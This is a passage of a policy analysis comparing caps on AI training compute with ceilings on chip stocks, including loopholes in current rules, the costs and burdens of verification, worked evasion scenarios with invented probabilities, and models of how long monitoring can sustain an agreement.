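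Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute materially changed a model's capabilities. The rule is also hard to apply when the original developer has not disclosed its compute.

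California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned models, according to a State Assembly analysis. A fixed figure is easier to apply because the second company needs only its own records. But it can still be too high to cover the cases that worried the lawyers, which involved small amounts of compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit on further training, at 10²³ FLOP.

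### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The new model can gain some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. In a hypothetical example, training the teacher takes 10²⁶ FLOP, generating its answers takes 10²⁴, and training the new model takes 5 × 10²⁴.

| Rule | Compute counted for the new model |
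|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 5 × 10²⁴, since neither mentions data generation |
| EU guidelines | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre's definition | 1.06 × 10²⁶ |

The new model stays below the threshold under all three governments' rules. A limit on chip stocks would hardly hinder its training, because 1,000 H100s could finish it in about five months. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original act would have covered the model regardless of the compute used to train it, because the act included models distilled from a frontier model. The 2026 amendment deleted that clause.

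The EU's figure is higher because its guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher model, which is by far the largest share in this example.

### Consumer chips, rented chips and government projects

A register of data-centre chips leaves out the graphics chips in home computers. Volunteers have pooled these chips before, and the scientific project Folding@home had about 280,000 of them at its peak. Kryś and colleagues warn that the project's total speed is weak evidence about AI training, which is a very different kind of work, and they leave open how much training consumer chips could support. Watching for unusually large purchases would affect far fewer people than registering every gaming computer, which would intrude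 on millions to close a gap of unknown size.

Renting lets a developer train a model on chips that someone else owns. If a company rents 50,000 chips in each of two foreign countries, both countries can keep accurate registers and stay within their ceilings on chip stocks while the company trains one model on all 100,000. The company's home government may have the legal power to cap the run but no access to the chips. The host governments have access but may not know that both rentals are being used for the same run.

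Executive Order 14110 tried to address part of this problem with identity checks. It would have required American cloud companies to make their foreign resellers record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The requirement would not have covered a foreign cloud company that owned its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can also divide its work among providers, each of which sees only its own records.

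Government projects are a harder problem because the state that makes the rules also asks for the exemption. California and New York exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The bill published by the New York State Senate also defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organisation. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. These exemptions make sense in a state law about company disclosures, but a treaty that copied them would leave out some of the actors most likely to evade it.

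Barnett warns that states may be unwilling to include chips in sensitive military data centres. If a treaty left those chips out of both the stock count and the workload checks, the exemption would make both controls fail there. Negotiators could instead exempt military sites from workload checks but still count their chips. By the earlier calculation, a military limit of about 80 chips would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP take a year, and a limit of about 79,000 would do the same for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Counting the chips would still reveal something about a state's military computing, though much less than inspecting the workloads.

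### Repairs and what they cost

The least intrusive fix is for both rules to use the same unit, counting the same kind of operation at the same bit length and treating sparsity the same way. They would also need a single estimation method. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two, one based on the hardware used and one on the model's architecture, which could put the same run on different sides of a threshold.

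Drafters should also derive the cluster threshold from the run threshold. Preventing unregistered clusters from finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year requires a cluster threshold of about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 7,900 H100s, which is about a thirteenth of the figure in Executive Order 14110. For the EU's run threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the equivalent is 790 H100s. These lower thresholds would require many more owners to register.

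The two figures would then have to change together. Suppose a government kept the order's cluster threshold but lowered the run threshold to 10²⁵ because training methods had improved. A cluster just below the registration threshold could exceed the run threshold in three days instead of 29.

**Adding up compute by developer** would cover successive runs, divided runs and most rented chips. Governments would total the compute that a company, its affiliates and its contractors put into one model and its successors, wherever the chips were. Cloud companies would have to share customer information, which Kryś and colleagues also consider important for detecting runs split among providers.

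*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a milder version, in which each provider tracks a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours under the assumptions used here, so a warning at 10 percent would come after 6.9 million. But a customer who split the run equally among 20 providers would need only 3.5 million from each, and none would raise a warning. Some body would therefore have to combine the totals, and it would hold a commercially valuable record of who is training what. It would also need to identify the customers behind front companies.

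Aguirre's definition would close the distillation gap by counting the compute behind everything that went into a model. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied the data. The count continues back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. It excludes trial models that the developer discarded based on human judgement.

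Under this definition, a student who trained a tiny model on answers from a 10²⁶ FLOP system would have to declare more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That would still be legal under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. But combining the definition with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose would outlaw almost any new model that learned from a current leading system.

Measuring the total would also be difficult. The student's developer would need the leading company's training figures, which are usually secret, and inspectors would have to decide what counts as a significant human change. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the Bundestag lobby register, objects even to the EU's narrower rule. It asks regulators to stop requiring developers to track compute for synthetic data, because developers are unlikely to use a whole generated dataset in the final training. A treaty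 could limit the burden by counting a teacher's compute only when its outputs make up a large share of the training data, though inspectors would then need access to that data.

Overlapping coverage adds the most independence. Executive Order 14110 would have covered a large run on a cluster slightly too small to meet the cluster condition if it had required cloud companies to report foreign customers who met either that condition or the model condition. Rules could also require both the developer and the chip owner to report every large run, so that an evader would need false records from two organisations.

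Overlap between the two controls means more reporting of harmless work and more scrutiny of customers. To report how much training a customer has done, a cloud company has to learn something about what the chips are computing. Overlap also adds less when the same company owns the chips and trains the models. Google does both on a large scale, so it would write both reports about its own runs, and inspectors would need evidence from outside the company to check either one.

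## Weighing the verification burden against the added protection

Every check costs money, exposes secrets or hinders harmless work. Whether a second control is worthwhile depends on how much inspection it adds to what the first already requires and how much harder it makes an evader's best way around the limits.

### Shared work and added work

Once inspectors have found and counted the chips, which both controls need, a ceiling on chip stocks adds mostly administrative work. Officials have to decide who owns each chip, convert the totals to H100-equivalents, and make owners sell or dismantle any excess. A cap on training runs is much harder to verify because inspectors also have to establish what the chips computed. A government that already verifies a run cap therefore has most of what it needs for a ceiling, but one that starts with a ceiling still has to do most of the work of verifying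 a cap.

Suppose, using invented figures, that finding and counting chips costs $60 million a year, the ceiling's paperwork $5 million and workload inspection $35 million. The two controls together cost $100 million if they share one count and $160 million if each has its own. With a shared count, one missed site defeats both controls. The extra $60 million pays for a second chance to find that site. Recounting a random tenth of the known sites would cost far less and would expose false records there, but it would not find an unlisted site.

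### What the inspections involve

Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in, but most of the technology for checking workloads is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. A meter inside each chip to count its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had one. The meters would arrive too late for the cap in the earlier example, which lasts 2.6 years.

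Power meters already exist, but they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to evade detection. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless jobs, 10,000 such jobs would produce 500 false alarms for inspectors to investigate.

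Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work. In Cankaya's design, the operator commits to its records first and the inspectors then choose entries at random, so the operator cannot prepare only the entries they will check. The sample can be small. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours under the assumptions used earlier. If rerunning always exposes a false entry, inspectors watching 10,000 chips for a year would need to check about 380 randomly chosen chip-hours for a 95 percent chance of catching the run. With a million chips, they would need to check about 38,000. A lower stock ceiling would reduce the required sample in proportion.

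The reruns need computers that both sides trust not to leak the operator's code, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The hardware would be fairly cheap. At the earlier price of $30,000 per H100, a thousand would cost $30 million. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) puts the cost of a typical 20-megawatt data centre at $100 million to $200 million, excluding computers, so housing a thousand chips at the same cost per megawatt would add roughly $6 million to $13 million. These sums leave out staff, networking and the security needed to make the site trustworthy, which could easily cost more than the chips.

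The burden of protecting secrets is harder to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the data. Verifying a stock ceiling reveals how many chips an owner has and roughly where they are, while verifying a run cap may reveal models and code, which are worth far more to a rival.

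Scher and Thiergart suggest a less intrusive check that needs no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the traffic needed to train one model across many groups. This would work well for a high cap, since one group would need about 62 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the same group could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days without using the slow links, so a low cap would require smaller groups.

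The ceiling on chip stocks would account for most of the lost legitimate use, because the chips that could train a prohibited model also serve ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use, but they still expect that their agreement would mean forgoing some benefits of AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Restrictions could eventually reach households. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A allows for tradable quotas on consumer chips, or for redesigning them to prevent AI training, if production is heading for about twice its current level.

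### How the number of sites grows

The number of places to inspect depends on the smallest site that matters. Pilz and Heim estimated how many data centres there were in 2023, with 70 percent confidence intervals. The middle columns below use the usual assumptions about chip speed and Pilz and Heim's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, ignoring cooling.

| Power capacity | H100s it could run | Largest run it could finish in a year | Data centres at least this large |
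|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 78,000 | About 10²⁷ FLOP | 110 to 225 |
| 10 megawatts | 7,800 | About 10²⁶ FLOP | 335 to 1,325 |
| 0.1 megawatts | 78 | About 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 to 30,000 |

If each team of four inspected one site a week for 40 weeks a year, visiting every site once a year would take between 34 and 133 inspectors for data centres above 10 megawatts, and 1,000 to 3,000 for those above 0.1 megawatts. Keeping two permanent inspectors at every site would take 670 to 2,650 people for the larger sites and 20,000 to 60,000 for all sites above 0.1 megawatts. Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies would compete to hire them.

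These figures overstate the routine work, because most data centres contain few or no AI chips and inspectors could rule out many of them with one visit each. But the counts are old. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) found that the largest cloud and internet companies alone had 1,136 large data centres at the end of 2024, twice as many as five years earlier. Synergy did not use the 10-megawatt threshold, but the number of data centres above it is now probably near or beyond the top of Pilz and Heim's range.

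The draft by Scher and colleagues requires moving chips into fewer buildings, which would cut the number of routine visits but not the number of buildings where someone might hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more actors can break the rules, though it does not make any one monitored chip harder to watch.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the annual cost of enforcing a ceiling, verifying a cap, or searching for hidden sites. Published estimates also seem to be lacking for the damage from leaked secrets and the value of the computing that a ceiling would prevent. Any claim that a second control is worth its cost therefore rests on judgement.

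### The five routes compared

The protection is just as hard to measure, but a worked example shows which assumptions matter. In this example, a state with 100,000 declared chips wants to train a dangerous model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, although training runs are capped at 10²⁴ FLOP. A ceiling on chip stocks would reduce the state to 10,000 declared chips, and training the model on them would take 290 days instead of 29. All the probabilities below are invented.

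| Route | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A. Undeclared chips | The register has a 30 percent chance of missing a site with 10,000 chips. Searches have a 50 percent chance per year of finding it. A separate inspectorate finds half the sites that the first one misses. |
| B. Hidden run on declared chips | The state has a 10 percent chance of permanently deceiving the workload inspectors. Otherwise they have an 80 percent chance each month of noticing the run. |
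| C. Divided run | The plan needs 625 sites with 16 chips each and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Counting small holdings for the ceiling halves this, and a separate count halves it again. |
| D. Permitted run | There is a 5 percent chance that the cap is already too high. With no cap, the whole run is legal. |
| E. Open withdrawal | Other governments have a 10 percent chance each month of stopping the run. |

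The example also assumes that the training works and that inspectors can stop any run they notice. "Separate checks" means two inspectorates each find and count the chips for themselves.

| Route | Run cap alone | Ceiling alone | Both, shared checks | Both, separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Undeclared chips | 17% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| B. Hidden run on declared chips | 29% | No cap to evade | 10% | 10% |
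| C. Divided run | 10% | No cap to evade | 5% | 2.5% |
| D. Permitted run | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| E. Open withdrawal | 90% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| **Highest: the adaptive evader's chance** | **90%** | **100%** | **37%** | **37%** |
| **Highest without withdrawal** | **29%** | **100%** | **17%** | **10%** |

The last row applies to companies, which cannot leave a treaty, and to states that want to avoid the sanctions for leaving.

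A ceiling on chip stocks fails on its own because 10,000 chips can legally complete the run in 290 days. Adding the ceiling to a cap on training runs helps a great deal if a government withdraws, because it gives other governments nine more months to act. It also makes a hidden run on declared chips much harder, because inspectors have longer to notice it. Separate checks on the two limits help only against secret evasion.

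These benefits depend on the absolute size of the ceiling. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, China has about 1.12 million H100-equivalents. A tenfold cut would leave 112,000, enough to finish the same run in 26 days. China would have to give up about 99 percent of its chips to make the run take 290 days, and the United States would have to give up an even larger share. A ceiling that either country might accept would provide much less time than the table suggests.

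The next table changes two assumptions, one at a time. In the first case, the register is twice as likely to miss the hidden site. In the second, better training methods reduce the compute needed for the dangerous model to 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Case | Can the evader withdraw? | Run cap alone | Ceiling alone | Both, shared checks | Both, separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | Yes | 90% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
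| | No | 29% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| Register misses 60% | Yes | 90% | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| | No | 35% | 100% | 35% | 17% |
| Model needs 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | 99% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| | No | 87% | 100% | 29% | 29% |

The order of the four arrangements never reverses, but some of the differences between them disappear. When the register is poor, a ceiling that relies on it adds nothing against a secret evader, who can use undeclared chips. When the dangerous model needs less compute, the ceiling no longer delays a withdrawing state for long, and separate chip counts stop mattering because the easiest secret route is now a hidden training run on declared chips. The figures in the last two rows may also be too low, since they leave routes C and D unchanged even though better methods would make both easier.

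### A second control or better tracking

Suppose a government already caps training runs and can afford only one more measure, either a limit on chip stocks that relies on the same checks as the cap or better tracking that halves the register's chance of missing a site.

| Situation | Cap alone | Cap and ceiling | Cap and better tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret evader, register misses 30% | 29% | 17% | 29% |
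| Secret evader, register misses 60% | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| State that can withdraw | 90% | 37% | 90% |

In the first row the evader's best route is a hidden run on declared chips, so tracking doesn't help and the ceiling does. In the second row the best route is undeclared chips, and the reverse is true. The rule for choosing is to compare

(evader's best chance before − evader's best chance after) / cost

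for each option and to buy the one with the highest value.

Governments should also apply the rule to combinations of measures, because testing each one separately can lead them to conclude wrongly that none is worth the money. For example, if the register missed the site 51 percent of the time, undeclared chips and a hidden run would each succeed 29 percent of the time. Buying only the ceiling or only better tracking would not help, because the evader would switch to the other route. Buying both would cut the evader's best chance of success to 15 percent.

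Nobody yet knows what the two options would cost, and the assumption that they cost the same may be badly wrong. The paperwork for a ceiling is cheap, but the computing it prevents could be worth billions of dollars. Better tracking prevents no legitimate computing and improves both controls. Tracking is the better option to fund first if the main worry is secret evasion and the register is doubtful, while the ceiling has the stronger case if the main worry is withdrawal.

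### When more checks make things worse

The calculations so far assume that adding a check does not weaken the existing ones. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this assumption can be false. Many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that adding them could reduce security.

Sagan gave three reasons why redundancy can make a system less safe. Extra parts can introduce an error that disables the whole system, people may do less when they think a colleague will do the job, and people who feel safer may take more risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates the second reason with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects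 that having so many reviewers was part of the problem.

All three mechanisms could affect both a stock ceiling and a run cap. An evader could use a combined list of known chips to learn which hidden sites inspectors had missed. If each person with access had an independent 1 percent chance of selling the list, the chance of a leak would be 18 percent with 20 people and 63 percent with 100. Adding a second inspectorate would increase this risk by giving more people access, and keeping separate lists would reduce it only if few people could see both.

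In the worked example, shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit. With both controls and shared checks, the workload inspectors' monthly chance of noticing a hidden run could fall from 80 percent to about 15 percent before the run became as easy as under the cap alone, because the ceiling gives them ten times as long to notice it. The register's staff have less room for carelessness. If they relaxed because workload inspectors were also visiting sites, and their chance of missing the hidden site rose from 30 to 51 percent, a secret evader would do as well as before the ceiling existed.

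Overconfidence may be the likeliest problem, because it doesn't require inspectors to misbehave. Governments that had a ceiling on chip stocks might feel safe enough to raise the run cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a dangerous model started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would then reach the cap in 1.3 years instead of 2.6.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, replied that Sagan's warning depends on how strong these effects are. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), he reworked Sagan's example of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table gives the team's chance of success if any one effective guard is enough.

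| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth guard makes the whole team useless under Sagan's assumption but makes almost no difference under Bunn's multiplying version. Bunn considers his version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't expect the guards to become worthless. By the same reasoning, a second inspectorate for an AI agreement would probably add less protection than its staff could achieve alone, but a complete collapse of protection is unlikely.

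Bunn also notes that a larger force can protect itself better against traitors, for example by never leaving one person alone with critical equipment. The same rule would stop a single inspector from altering a chip register, though not from memorising part of it. But Bunn adds to Sagan's worries too, citing interviews at some American nuclear plants which suggested that rushed expansion after 2001 had led to tired guards, weaker vetting and shorter training. A treaty that suddenly needed 3,000 inspectors would have the same difficulty.

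Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Common errors reduced security as a facility hired more guards, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the facility more exposed to common errors. Because the simulation is built from Sagan's hypotheses, it can test their logic but not whether they are true of real guards. In an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan kept supervisory capacity fixed as the number of guards grew, so each round of hiring made infiltration more likely. Governments could avoid that problem by expanding vetting and supervision along with the inspectorate.

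Ghaffarzadegan reports that George Apostolakis, also replying to Sagan, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. The same concern applies to AI controls, because a stock ceiling cannot do a run cap's job, as the 100 percent in the ceiling-alone column shows. Governments that thought of the two as interchangeable backups would be overconfident from the start.

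A fourth problem, from Norman, is that dedicated workers get around checks that get in their way. People prop open locked doors and write down complicated passwords. An engineer with a deadline might run an urgent job without logging it. Such shortcuts would be harmless in themselves, but inspectors used to seeing them would find it harder to recognise a real violation. The run cap is more exposed to this problem than the ceiling, because the cap interferes with daily work.

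Bunn's best suggestion is to run tests. American nuclear facilities stage mock attacks to see whether their guards can defeat a specified threat. Before relying on an AI agreement, governments could similarly have a team hide a few hundred chips or disguise a training run, then compare how often one inspectorate and two inspectorates detect the violation. Inspectors who know that a test is under way will be unusually alert, so the results would overstate their usual performance, but they would still be better than the invented figures used here.

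### The value of buying time

In the worked example, most of the ceiling's benefit comes from making a prohibited run take longer. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates what that extra time is worth by modeling a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, a follower that secretly resumes work can use methods leaked from the leader as well as its own research. Leaks supply about 81 percent of its progress at first, and less as it catches up.

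The leader has to detect a violation and restart its own work before the follower catches up, and it has less time to do this as computing power grows. An agreement continues after each review only if both countries can maintain enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret breakout that goes unanswered. The minimum amount of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month that it would expose a secret advance, is

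m = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

where w is the number of months available to respond. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
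| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If governments needed two months to restart their programmes, that point would come after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9-month limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. The end date therefore depends heavily on the monitoring cost, which Gan chose for illustration. That cost covers only resources and leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to a rival.

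The monitoring in this model deters cheating without reliably catching it. At the minimum level, a secret advance still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding, but the 32 percent chance of getting caught makes cheating no better on average than cooperating. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would impose a burden of about 5.2 on the same scale, more than three times what cooperation is worth. Governments that fear even one dangerous model would find the minimum level far too weak.

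If a ceiling froze computing power from the start, the monitoring burden would stay at or below 0.86, and the agreement could in principle continue beyond month 18.9. Slower growth would also help. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date would come earlier, at month 10.9 rather than month 18.9.

However, the burden of the ceiling would have to be small enough. Cooperation is worth 1.5, and monitoring initially subtracts 0.86, which leaves 0.64. If enforcing the ceiling and giving up new chips reduced either country's payoff by more than that, it would do better by racing, and the ceiling would prevent the agreement it was meant to prolong. With the run cap alone, the two countries would still have cooperated for 18.9 months.

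How negotiators divide the chips also matters. The follower's shortage of computing power is part of what gives the leader time to respond, so an equal ceiling that let the follower build up to the leader's level would shorten the time it was meant to extend. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. An agreement needs at least 6.89 months, so the two countries would never start cooperating unless monitoring became cheaper. Freezing both countries at their present stocks would avoid this, but the follower would have to accept permanently having fewer chips. Cutting both to the same low level might also work, if the cut slowed the follower's research by more than equality sped it up.
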